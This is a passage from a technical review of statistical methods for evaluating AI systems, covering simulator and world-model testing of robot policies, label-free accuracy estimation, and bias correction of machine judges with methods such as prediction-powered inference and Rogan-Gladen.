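The result was very different for a four-legged robot, which was scored on how closely it followed a commanded speed and direction. The correlation between real and simulated error over 200 paired trials was only 0.07, and adding 400 simulated trials reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. The correlation rose to 0.62, but those pairs could no longer be used for the estimate, so the variance fell by only 6%. Luo and colleagues equate the improvement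 with 38% more real tests, but that figure appears to leave out the training pairs, because a 6% reduction in variance is equivalent to only about 6% more tests.

The true answer is unknown in these experiments, so they measure precision but not coverage. Badithela and colleagues tested the *Sim2Val* method with one simulator standing in for the real world, and found signs that the method's coverage can fall as simulated trials are added. Luo and colleagues also warn that developers tend to record interesting or dangerous situations, which breaks the random-sampling assumption. They add that an average gives little information about rare accidents.

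The follow-up by Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), *X4Val*, removes the need to simulate each real trial. It uses whatever related data exist, such as tests of earlier policies or drives in another region, to train a predictor of real performance. The scenes used in the estimate, both those with real results and those with only predictions, must still come from the target population. The predictor must not have been trained on the real results used for the correction. On driving and robot manipulation, the method reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%, equivalent to running about 1.6 times as many real trials.

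### Evaluation inside learned world models

Physics simulators take a lot of work to set up for each new scene. A world model can instead start from a single image, because it is a video generator that learns to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. A person or another model then watches the generated video and decides whether the robot succeeded. The machine label can be wrong because the video is unrealistic or because the judge misreads it.

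Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, evaluated six policies on the same 90 real-world sessions. For each session, their world model generated a video from the first image and the policy's actions, and GPT-5 judged the video. The six predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and were off by 2.4 points on average. The only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success.

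With only six policies, a standard 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.85 to 0.998. The policies' actions were also fixed in advance, so the policies did not react to the generated images. If those actions came from the real sessions, as the set-up suggests, a new policy would need real trials before the world model could evaluate it.

*RoboWorld* (2026) tests the harder case, in which each policy sees a generated image, chooses an action and receives the next one. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting ranking of eight policies closely matched a real-world leaderboard. The whole evaluation took 100 hours of computing on H100 graphics chips.

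### Policy averages and individual trials

The number of real trials the world model can replace depends on how well its results correlate with real results on single trials, just as translation metrics depend on correlation on individual items. A correlation of 0.983 between policy averages therefore does not mean that the world model can replace most real trials.

Suppose six policies have real success rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 60%, and a simulator generates successes at random at each policy's real rate, regardless of the scene. Over 90 sessions, the correlation between the real and simulated averages would be about 0.93, and with more sessions it would approach 1. But within any one policy, the simulated results would not help predict which sessions succeed, so the correction would save no trials.

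The correlation in *RoboWorld* rises with the number of trials because averaging over more trials reduces the chance variation in each policy's score. It does not make the world model better at predicting a single trial.

In *WALL-SS*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of correlation. They ran five versions of a policy on six tasks, with 20 matched starting points per task, giving 600 pairs of real and generated trials. Blinded annotators judged the outcomes.

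The correlation was 0.93 across the 30 averages, one for each task and version, and 0.76 across the 600 individual trials. The savings formula should use the correlation across individual trials, which gives a largest possible gain of about 2.3-fold, rather than the 7.4-fold that 0.93 would give. Even 2.3-fold is probably too high for a single version on a single task, because part of the 0.76 comes from some tasks being easier and some versions better.

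Averages are still useful for deciding which policies deserve real trials. The world model in *WALL-SS* picked the best version on four of the six tasks, and on average its picks scored only 2.5 points below the best version in real success. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses agreement between policy averages as its central measure. Some of these correlations rest on very little data. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares three policies, with five real trials per policy on each task.

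### World models tend to be optimistic

In *WALL-SS*, 45 of the 332 trials that failed in reality succeeded in the generated video. The excess of successes in the video was largest where the robot had to make contact or insert one object into another. The training data are a likely cause, because most robot recordings show successes. If the gripper lifts an object nearly every time it closes in the data, the model can learn to attach the object to the gripper even across a visible gap.

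*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) also reports slightly inflated scores on three of four tasks. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing world models showed failed grasps as successes, which inflated the scores of weak policies most. Its reference labels came from a physics simulator, so that result does not involve real robots.

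Correcting this optimism requires real trials of the policy being tested, because a correction measured on a strong policy would be too small for a weak one. A correction also may not carry over from one task to another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared six world models on a real robot and found that one reproduced failures best for sweeping up rubbish and another for collecting clothes.

### Automatic success labels on real robots

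A machine can also label physical trials. Badithela and colleagues describe a 2025 system, also named AutoEval, in which fine-tuned models detect whether a real robot succeeded and then reset the scene. This saves people's time but not robot time. Correcting for labelling errors would take little work, since a person only has to watch a random sample of the recorded trials.

Success classifiers can also overestimate success. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) checked an automatic judge on 48 labelled episodes. The judge recognised all 24 successes but only 18 of the 24 failures. At those rates, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time would appear to succeed 40% of the time. Using human labels to correct the judge's estimate could make each human label worth at most 1.6 human labels used alone. In *RoboCoach* (2026), a model called RoboMeter judged from generated video whether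 a robot had completed one stage of a task and could start the next. Its F1 score was 84%, but the effect of its errors on a measured success rate can't be determined from F1 alone.

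## Estimating performance with no reference labels for the new task

Nearly every corrected estimate so far has needed some reference labels for the model and task under evaluation. Often none exist, such as when a hospital starts using a classifier on scans that nobody has read, or when a company wants to know how good a chatbot is on the day of its release. Evaluators can still estimate performance by predicting accuracy from the unlabelled data, as Deng and Zheng do, or by assuming that the machine labels are about as wrong on the new task as they were on earlier tasks that have reference labels. Both approaches depend on assumptions that the new data cannot confirm.

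### Why some assumption is always needed

Suppose a classifier reports an illness whenever a scan shows a spot. At the hospital that developed it, half the patients are ill, and a spot appears in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. The classifier is therefore right 80% of the time. At a second hospital, 360 of 1,000 patients have a spot, and nobody knows who is ill. Here are two explanations that fit:

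| | A spot means the same as before | The illness is rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with a spot | 270 | 90 |
| Healthy, with a spot | 90 | 270 |
| Ill, without a spot | 80 | 10 |
| Healthy, without a spot | 560 | 630 |
| Classifier's accuracy | 83% | 72% |

The left-hand column shows covariate shift. The mix of inputs has changed, but the chance of each label given the input has not, so 75% of patients with a spot are ill, as at the first hospital. The right-hand column shows label shift. Ill and healthy patients each have spots as often as before, but only 10% of patients are ill. The scans and the classifier's outputs are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only these must give the same estimate for both, and that estimate will be wrong for at least one of them. If the link between spots and illness could change in any way, the accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

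*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be worked out only if the assumptions about the data determine the probability of each label for every input. Those probabilities would also be enough to build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as building that classifier.

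A few reference labels can help a lot here. Three quarters of the patients with a spot are ill under one explanation and one quarter under the other, so testing ten of these patients would usually show which explanation is closer to the truth.

### Altered copies of a labelled dataset

For handwritten digits, Deng and Zheng's method works like this:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of a labelled set that the classifier did not train on, and calculate its accuracy on each copy.
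2. Measure how far each copy is from the training data, using the classifier's internal features.
3. Fit a line that predicts accuracy from distance.
4. Measure the distance for the unlabelled set and read its accuracy off the line.

The distance in step 2 is the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of the features. For a single feature, it is the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Accuracy fell as distance grew, with a rank correlation of about −0.91 for both digits and natural images.

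Deng and Zheng also trained a small neural network that receives the means and a summary of the covariances as well as the distance. They compared both versions with a simpler rule, which counts an answer as correct if the classifier's confidence is above a fixed threshold. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

| Unlabelled test set | True accuracy | Line | Neural network | Confidence above 0.7 | Confidence above 0.9 |
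|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 10.1 | 7.0 |
| Postal digits (USPS) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 43.6 | 32.9 |
| Pascal photographs | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 78.6 |
| Caltech photographs | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 93.3 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet photographs | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 90.2 | 81.3 |

The line's estimate was almost 14 points too low on Caltech because distance measures how unusual images are rather than how difficult they are to classify. Caltech's photographs have plain backgrounds, which makes them very different from the training images but also easier to classify. The fixed threshold of 0.7 beat the neural network on photographs but failed badly on digits, and an evaluator without labels could not know which threshold to trust.

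These are only five real test sets. Deng and Zheng also point out that the method would still produce an accuracy estimate if the new images belonged to entirely different classes, and that the estimate would be wrong.

### Confidence thresholds and energy

Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), chooses the threshold from labelled data instead of fixing it in advance. If a classifier is right on 80% of its labelled images, ATC picks the confidence that 80% of those images exceed, say 0.65. If 62% of the new images exceed 0.65, the estimated accuracy is 62%. ATC needs no altered copies. It assumes that the share of images above the threshold equals the accuracy on the new data, as it does on the labelled data.

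The version of ATC based on the entropy of the classifier's probabilities had an average error of 0.8 points on newly collected versions of ImageNet and 4.9 points on artificially corrupted ones. ATC did much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar kinds of object, as when a classifier trained on some breeds of dog is tested on others. On four datasets built to test this, its error was 4 to 10 points with familiar kinds and 7 to 18 points with new ones. All the other methods tested did even worse on the new kinds.

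Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation*, use a different summary of the classifier's output. Before converting its output to probabilities, a classifier gives every class a raw score s. The energy of an image is

energy = −log Σ exp(s)

where the sum runs over the classes, so an image with a high score for some class has low energy. Their measure, meta-distribution energy, combines the energies E of all N images in a set:

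measure = log Σ exp(E) − average E

Adding the same amount to every energy leaves the measure unchanged, so it depends on how much the energies vary between images. It also grows with log N, so the evaluator should compare sets of equal size. As in Deng and Zheng's method, a line fitted on altered, labelled copies converts the measure to an accuracy.

Peng and colleagues report these average errors, in percentage points, on real datasets that differ from the training data:

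| Method | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | More classes (TinyImageNet) | Text (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 8.5 | 11.1 | 17.0 |
| ATC | 8.2 | 11.4 | 15.8 |
| Agreement between separately trained models | 5.9 | 8.7 | 12.4 |
| Meta-distribution energy | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5.8 |

The text task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and every method did worse on it than on images. The comparison may make the new method look somewhat better than it is. On one newly collected version of CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues found an error of 4.9 points for ATC, while Garg and colleagues had found 2.9 with other classifiers.

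The energy method's errors also grew sharply when some classes had at most a fifth as many images as others. The altered copies had balanced classes, so the fitted line could not account for label shift like that in the hospital example.

All these methods take their evidence from the model under test, whose confidence may become misleading on unfamiliar data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) therefore adds a general-purpose foundation model as a second source of evidence. This may help, but it relies on another assumption, that the foundation model performs better on the new data.

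### Medical segmentation

*Performance Estimation for Supervised Medical Image Segmentation Models on Unlabeled Data* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well a segmentation model outlines an organ or lesion in a medical image. It uses UniverSeg, a general model that learns a new segmentation task from a set of example images and outlines.

In one method, the model under test outlines the unlabelled images, and UniverSeg uses those outlines as examples to segment the original training images, for which the true outlines are known. If the examples are poor, UniverSeg's results should be poor too. To convert UniverSeg's score into an estimate for the model under test, the researchers saved 20 versions of that model during training and fitted a line relating UniverSeg's scores to the versions' true scores on a labelled test set.

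They tested this on six datasets covering X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound and skin photographs. For the Dice score, which measures the overlap between two outlines on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimates had an average error of 0.025, ranging from 0.007 on one ultrasound dataset to 0.059 on abdominal CT. The correlation between estimated and true scores averaged 0.96 for Dice but only 0.70 for recall, the share of the true region that the model finds.

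The test was fairly easy in two ways. The correlations compare versions of one model from early to late in training, and a method can tell these apart without being able to tell apart two good models. The "unseen" images also came from the same six datasets, so a model's score on the labelled test images should predict its score on the unseen ones well, even without UniverSeg. The main results do not compare UniverSeg with this baseline. The experiments also do not cover the difficult case of a new hospital with a different scanner or different patients.

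### Language models

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the entropy of those probabilities measures how uncertain the prediction is. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) summarises these entropies for each answer and trains a small classifier to predict from the summary whether the answer is correct. Averaging the classifier's predictions over an unlabelled benchmark gives an estimate of the model's accuracy on it.

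They tested nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten mathematics and science benchmarks. With labels from one easy and one very hard benchmark, the average error on the other eight was between 3 and 15 points, depending on the model. With labels from two benchmarks of medium difficulty, it was 9 to 19 points. A single labelled benchmark was not enough, with typical errors of 20 to 27 points. The labelled benchmarks have to cover the range of difficulty that the evaluator expects, much as Deng and Zheng's altered copies have to resemble the new images.

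ATC, the older threshold method, remains competitive. When it used the highest entropy in each answer, its typical error across all choices of training benchmarks was 8 points, compared with 13 for the main version of the new method. The two tied at 9 points when the training data combined the easy and very hard benchmarks. But ATC's error reached 20 points with some other summaries of the answer, so the evaluator has to choose the right summary.

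The new method sometimes estimated accuracy on a benchmark well even when it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, because its errors on individual answers cancelled out in the average. A signal this weak would save very few labels in a corrected estimate, as with simulated robot trials.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro predicted a machine judge's scores for open-ended conversations in categories they had left out of training. The correlation with the judge's actual scores reached 0.91 for one model, but the predictions tracked those scores closely for only four of the nine models. Even for those four, the judge's scores may differ from people's.

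Other signals have similar difficulties. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method for calibrating token probabilities that worked well on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities on mathematics from other datasets. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) finds that the spread of a model's internal representations rises with the share of correct answers in three Llama models. In one test, however, the smallest model's spread rose only from 0.190 at 30% correct to 0.194 at 100%. With standard errors of up to 0.002, that difference is too small to estimate accuracy from.

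*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) has a language model predict a benchmark score from a description of the task and set-up, without using any of the evaluated model's answers. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses unlabelled prompts to measure how much users' requests change, and finds large differences over time, between groups and between places. An evaluator can treat such a change as a sign that an old accuracy figure may be out of date, but can't work out the new accuracy from the size of the change alone.

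### Borrowing the errors of earlier tasks

An evaluator who has human and machine scores from similar tasks can measure how wrong the machine labels were on those tasks. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, calculate the gap between the human score and the machine score for each earlier task, such as evaluating an older chatbot. They then add the range of these gaps to the machine score on the new task to get a confidence interval.

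The key condition is that the tasks are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any set of results. The new task is then like a random draw from the same pool as the others, and its gap is equally likely to have any rank among all the gaps. With 19 earlier tasks, the new gap has a 1 in 20 chance of being the lowest and a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest, so it has a 90% chance of falling between the lowest and highest earlier gaps.

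Suppose a judge gives a new chatbot a win rate of 55%, and the human win rates for 19 older chatbots ranged from 4 points below the judge's to 2 points above. The 90% interval for the new chatbot's human win rate is then 51% to 57%. The method needs at least 19 earlier tasks (here, chatbots) to give a finite 90% interval.

This simple version covers the score that a new sample of human labels would give. A wider version covers the true score behind that sample. Neither assumes anything about the judge's accuracy. But the guarantee holds only on average over tasks, so 90% coverage is not assured for a chatbot already known to be unusual. When tasks are only roughly exchangeable, coverage can fall, depending on how much they differ. Giving more weight to the most similar tasks may reduce this loss of coverage, but the evaluator cannot measure the loss without reference labels for the new task.

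Tan and Zrnic tested the method on opinion surveys, with language models imitating the respondents, and on Arena votes, with a reward model as the judge:

| New task | Earlier tasks | Target coverage | Coverage, machine labels alone | Coverage with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about social groups, 2020 | 33 from 2016 | 85% | 3% | 97% |
| Presidential approval, two latest surveys | 40 from earlier surveys | 80% | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
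| Arena win rate, true score | All the other models | 90% | 19% | 100% |
| Arena win rate, score in the sample | All the other models | 90% | – | 91.8% |

The survey tests used earlier data to predict later results, as an evaluator would have to. But their tasks are not independent, since many come from the same survey and the same language model. The intervals were also wide, typically spanning 30 points on a 100-point scale for feelings about social groups.

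The Arena figure of 91.8% is weaker evidence than it looks. Tan and Zrnic left out each of 73 models in turn and used the others as earlier tasks. With this design, the interval must miss the models with the three lowest and three highest gaps and contain the other 67, which is 91.8%. Any 73 different gaps would give the same figure, however erratic the judge. Their test of Bradley-Terry scores has the same problem, since the interval must contain 28 of 30 models, which is the 93.3% they report. Testing whether the method works for new releases would require using only older models as the earlier tasks.

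The width of the Arena intervals is more informative. Intervals for the true win rate were typically 6.7 points wide, about as wide as an ordinary interval from 600 human votes. If new models are exchangeable with old ones, that is a useful estimate for release day. In a simulation where the judge's bias varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 90% intervals were about 50 points wide even with 40 earlier tasks. The method is therefore useful only when the judge's bias is fairly consistent across tasks.

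The past gaps will probably be too small if the judge's developers trained or tuned it on the earlier tasks' reference labels.

### Sharing labels between tasks

A safer compromise is to collect a few reference labels for every task and share information across tasks. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, use the other tasks' labels to learn how to convert machine scores into human scores. They apply this conversion to the new task's machine scores, then correct the result with the new task's own labels. If the conversion fits the new task poorly, the estimate becomes less precise, but the correction still removes the bias.

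They prove that this can beat tuned PPI only if the translation is nonlinear, because power tuning already allows for machine scores that are stretched or shifted. Suppose a judge scores three equally common types of answer 0, 0.5 and 1, while people score them 0, 0 and 1. The squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores is 0.75. A curve learned from other tasks would turn the judge's 0.5 into 0 and raise the squared correlation to 1.

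Emmenegger and colleagues tested the method on 72 tasks, each measuring how much a chatbot's answers to 186 election questions changed with the user's stated race or party. People rated 40 pairs of answers per task, with five ratings for each pair, and GPT-5-mini supplied the machine scores. Sharing labels narrowed the confidence intervals, but the team could not check their coverage because nobody had rated all 186 pairs.

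When GPT-5-mini's scores replaced human ones, coverage was too low if each task had few labels. Fixing λ at 1 instead of tuning it improved coverage and barely affected the error when the shared curve was good.

### Whether a judge's error rates carry over to the next model

A developer who has measured a judge on one model may want to reuse the result for the next. Reusing the gap between human and machine scores can fail even if the judge treats both models alike. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones:

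| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 50% | 90% |
| Judge's pass rate | 55% | 83% |
| Judge's pass rate minus true score | +5 points | −7 points |

Subtracting the old model's 5-point gap would put the new model at 78%, 12 points too low. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the right answer, (83 − 20)/(90 − 20) = 90%, because it uses the judge's error rates instead of that gap. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* confirms this in a simulation where the true score was 50% on the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% on the data used to measure the judge. The formula stayed unbiased throughout, unlike most of the other estimators.

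This works only if the error rates stay the same. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) states the same condition for its test of two models, where the judge must be equally accurate on both models' answers. In that test, the judge passes any answer that matches its own, so it will wrongly pass more answers from a model that shares its mistakes.

The condition has failed with real judges. In Fiedler's biology test, Mistral Large was far better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. The published pass rates for the Remote Labor Index judge imply that it passed at most 3.4% of the bad projects from the four earlier models, but at least 12.4% of those from GPT-5.5.

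Arena's result is more encouraging. The middle 90% or so of the gaps between the reward model's win rates and people's fell within a range of only 3.2 points. All 73 models did the same kind of task, and each win rate averaged thousands of votes. The Remote Labor Index judge, by contrast, had to grade work from models much more capable than those its developers had tuned it on. A small check on the new model would have exposed the problem. People would have accepted at most 35% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge passed, so a reviewer who checked a random 20 of them could expect to reject at least 13.

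## Simulated tests of what happens when assumptions fail

Experiments on real data can only test the mistakes that a particular judge makes. In a simulation, the experimenter invents both the human scores and the judge's scores, and so knows the true answer exactly, can make the judge's errors as large as necessary, and can break the rules for choosing labels to see how much damage results. But invented errors may not resemble real ones.

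### Nine tests and 2,046 scenarios

Arawjo ran many simulations to check evalstats, his software for analysing AI evaluations. He corrected nine common significance tests: three t-tests, two analyses of variance and four rank tests. The systems compared in each scenario were equally good, so any difference a test reported was a false positive. At the usual 5% significance level, a test should report a false positive in 5% of trials.

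The scenarios combined different numbers of items and human labels with different kinds of judge. The judge's bias was up to 0.3 standard deviations of the human scores, and its random noise ranged from almost zero to 28 standard deviations. Each test was run on 2,046 scenarios, with 200 trials each.

The corrected tests had average false-positive rates of 4.4% to 5.3%, compared with 15% to 17% for the same tests run on uncorrected judge scores. In the worst scenario for each corrected test, the rate was between 10% and 12.5%. With this many scenarios and only 200 trials in each, chance alone would produce a worst case of about 11%.

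Arawjo also used real judges on translations, chatbot votes, app reviews and privacy ratings. He gave every group in a comparison the same items and human scores but a different judge, so any difference between groups came from the judges. The uncorrected tests showed a false difference 57% to 97% of the time, and the corrected tests did so 4% to 6% of the time. The set-up was deliberately harsh, since researchers normally use the same judge for all systems.

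### False positives at high agreement

In these simulations, closer agreement between the judge and people often made false positives more likely. Researchers often cite close agreement to justify testing raw judge scores.

Suppose people would give two systems the same average score, but the judge scores system A 0.3 standard deviations too high. With 200 answers per system, an ordinary test on the judge's scores gives these results:

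| Correlation between judge and human scores, within each system | False positives |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 77% |

The bias is the same in each row. A judge with less noise correlates better with people, but its bias is also more likely to appear in the test as a real difference.

On continuous scores, Arawjo found the same steady rise. On 5-point rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers call "almost perfect", and fell back to 5% only above 0.99. Rounding partly explains this fall, because the score from a judge with almost no noise and a bias of less than half a point still rounds to the right whole number. On 7-point scales, where half a point is a smaller share of the spread, the risk peaked at 0.92 to 0.95.

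The usual measure of agreement for pass-or-fail scores is Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A higher κ reduced the risk, but a judge with a κ of 0.81 still produced about 37% false positives. In a simple example that gives a similar figure, two systems each produce 150 answers, half of which should pass, and the judge is wrong on 9.5% of each system's answers, so κ is 0.81 for both. If its mistakes on system A are all false passes and its mistakes on system B are evenly split between false passes and false fails, A appears to lead by 9.5 points. That lead would be statistically significant on an ordinary test in about 38% of such studies.

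A biased judge can also hide a real difference. In an example Arawjo constructed, new instructions improved a feedback tool's writing by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the judge favoured long answers. The judge's agreement with people was 0.83, yet it scored the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one. Correcting the judge's scores with 15 human labels per version gave an estimated improvement of 1.43 points.

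### A false finding from real judges

Arawjo demonstrated the problem on 860 essays by US students learning English. The essays covered four topics, and trained raters' average scores were nearly the same for each topic, from 3.06 to 3.15 out of 5. Arawjo also had six language models from different developers score the essays, and averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, this average agreed with the raters' scores at a weighted κ of 0.66, which penalises large disagreements more and is conventionally considered "substantial agreement" at this level.

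A standard test on the models' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), and follow-up tests found significant differences in three of the six pairs of topics. The raters' scores for all 860 essays show no such difference (p = 0.47). The models had scored essays on "Being busy" 0.15 points too high and those on "Distance learning" 0.06 points too low. The corrected test found no significant difference between topics (p = 0.31).

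Arawjo then redrew the human-labelled essays 300 times. The corrected analysis reported a false finding in 3.7% of draws, the same rate as an analysis of the human labels alone. The example shows that a false finding can occur despite random sampling, blinded raters and a panel of six judges. It does not show how often false findings occur in published work, because Arawjo chose these topics for their close true averages.

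### How good a judge, and how many labels

Arawjo recommends using a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against one below 0.2. These thresholds come from further simulations with 1,000 items, 15 to 200 human labels and six levels of judge quality. At a ρ² of 0.4, the human labels were worth 1.57 times their number on average, and at least 1.36 times. At 0.2, the gain was as low as 1.06-fold in some settings. He considers gains below 1.25-fold probably not worth the trouble.

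A corrected estimate remains valid even with a poor judge, so the thresholds concern whether the judge saves enough human labelling to be worth using. GPT-4 on chatbot votes would fall below them, as would even the best translation metrics, which saved 9 to 19% of human scores. That saving may be well worthwhile when each human verdict takes an hour of expert time. A judge that meets the threshold may still add little in a small study. With 30 human labels and 300 items in total, a ρ² of 0.4 adds the equivalent of only 17 human labels.

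It is also hard to tell which side of the threshold a judge falls on. If 30 labels give an estimated ρ² of 0.4, the 95% interval for normally distributed scores runs from about 0.12 to 0.65.

Arawjo requires at least 15 human labels per system and recommends 30. He chose the minimum by judgement, based loosely on his simulations, in which false positives were hardest to control at 15 labels without losing the ability to detect real differences. He recommends 30 partly because of how his software sets λ. Above 20 labels, it gives the estimate from the data more weight than the value that estimate is pulled towards.

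### Too few labels

With few labels, the main problem is estimating λ. Eyre and Madras (2024) point out in *Regression for the Mean* that the best λ is the slope of a line that predicts human scores from machine scores. A slope fitted to 15 or 20 points can be far off.

One test used more than 50,000 chatbot answers that people had marked as refusals or not to estimate how often each model refused. Tuned prediction-powered inference (PPI) had about 30% less error than the human labels alone for one model, but up to 20% more for another. The machine labels for the second model varied only half as much. The slope in tuned PPI is the covariance between the human and machine labels divided by the variance of the machine labels, so a small variance magnifies any error in the covariance.

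Their main remedy is ridge regression, which adds a positive number α to the denominator:

λ = Cov(Y, f) / (Var(f) + α)

This pulls λ towards zero, and the evaluator chooses α by testing different values on held-out parts of the labelled set. Eyre and Madras also replaced the straight line with an S-shaped curve, which suits pass-or-fail labels better. For the model on which tuned PPI had failed, both methods had about 10% less error than human labels alone. The improvement was largest at around 20 labels, and with more labels the ridge version behaved like ordinary tuned PPI. Common software limits λ to between 0 and 1, which might have prevented some of the failures, but Eyre and Madras did not apply this limit.

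Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated how good a machine annotator must be for tuned PPI to help at all. For normally distributed scores and an unlimited pool, its correlation with human scores must exceed 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 50. In that setting, the variance as a multiple of the variance from human labels alone is

1 − ρ² + (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1)

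The last term accounts for the variance added by estimating λ. With 20 labels and a ρ² of 0.12, about what GPT-4 achieved on chatbot votes, tuned PPI reduces the variance by 6% instead of 12%.

Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to choose λ and compute the estimate introduces bias and tends to make intervals too narrow. Cross-fitting avoids both problems. The evaluator splits the labels in half, uses each half to choose λ for the other, and averages the two estimates. But each λ comes from half as many labels, so with 20 labels the required correlation rises from 0.24 to 0.35.

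Arawjo found that cross-fitting gave slightly more accurate false-positive rates than his own method, which pulls λ towards a target estimated from the labels. But cross-fitting also gave wider intervals and failed more badly when the labels were not a random sample. With a strong judge, his method can detect slightly fewer real differences than ordinary tuned PPI.

### Labels not chosen at random

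People who choose what to label may pick answers that look suspicious or are easy to judge. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulates this on PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, by making answers that users had rejected about twice as likely to be selected as the others. The resulting bias was about as large as in a typical online opt-in survey. Yet with 5% of answers labelled, the correlation between an answer's outcome and whether it was selected was only about 0.03.

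Here is how such a selection affects different estimates. Suppose users rejected 30% of all answers, and rejected answers are twice as likely as others to enter the labelled sample. They then make up 46% of it. The judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer, and the pool is large:

| Method | Estimated rejection rate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 46% |
| PPI with λ tuned on these labels | 36% |
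| PPI with full weight | 33% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 30% |

Collecting more labels in the same way would only narrow the intervals around the wrong values. Using the judge removes part of the bias because it rejects 47% of the labelled answers but only 34% of the pool, which shows that the sample differs from the pool. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct estimate here because selection depended only on whether users rejected an answer, so the sample still gives the judge's true error rates. If every rejected answer the labellers picked had been obvious enough for the judge to catch, Rogan-Gladen would give 27%.

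*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with house prices predicted from satellite images. When the chance of observing a price depended on the price itself, every method tested was biased, including the one that used only observed prices.

In Arawjo's simulations of non-random labelling, the corrected tests had average false-positive rates of 4.7% to 6.3%. The averages probably stayed low because he compared equally good systems, so the same selection distorted both systems' results in much the same way. Some scenarios had much higher rates. The Friedman test, which ranks several systems on each item, reported a false difference in 59% of trials in its worst scenario. Three tests that compare systems on the same items (the paired t-test, the Wilcoxon test and repeated-measures analysis of variance) had the lowest worst-case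 rates, at 18% to 22%.

Evalstats has a partial safeguard for the average scores of single systems on numeric scales. It compares the judge's average on the labelled items with its average on the rest. If the gap is much larger than random sampling would explain, evalstats moves λ towards 1, as in the step from 36% to 33% in the table. A gap of two standard errors moves λ halfway to 1. The safeguard cannot detect a selection that the judge's scores do not reflect, and neither can human labels alone. The dependable remedy is to have a computer draw the sample.

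### Correcting for covariate shift

An evaluator can repair an unrepresentative sample if selection depended only on something visible in the inputs. The repair gives each labelled item a weight:

w = (how common such inputs are in the target population) / (how common they are in the labelled sample)

Suppose 80% of questions in the pool are short and 20% are long, but the labelled sample is split evenly. A model answers 90% of short questions correctly and 60% of long ones, so its true accuracy is 84%. The unweighted labelled sample gives an estimate of 75%. Weighting short questions by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and long ones by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 corrects the estimate to 84%.

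Such weights restored coverage in the ImageNet test by Boyeau and colleagues, but the experimenters had created the shift themselves and knew the selection probabilities up to a constant factor. In practice, evaluators usually have to estimate the weights, and any error in them biases the result.

Weighting also reduces precision. In the example with short and long questions, 100 labelled items give about as much information as 74 randomly sampled ones if scores vary equally within both groups. Weighting cannot help if the relation between inputs and labels has changed, for example if a spot on a scan indicates illness less often at a second hospital than at the first.

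### Selection at known probabilities

Uneven sampling causes no bias if the evaluator sets and records every item's chance of selection, as PP-Rank requires for pairs of chatbots. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues apply the same principle to individual test items, drawing one at a time without replacement. If the item drawn at step m had probability q, its weight is

1 + N/(N + n − m) × ( 1/((N + n − m + 1) q) − 1 )

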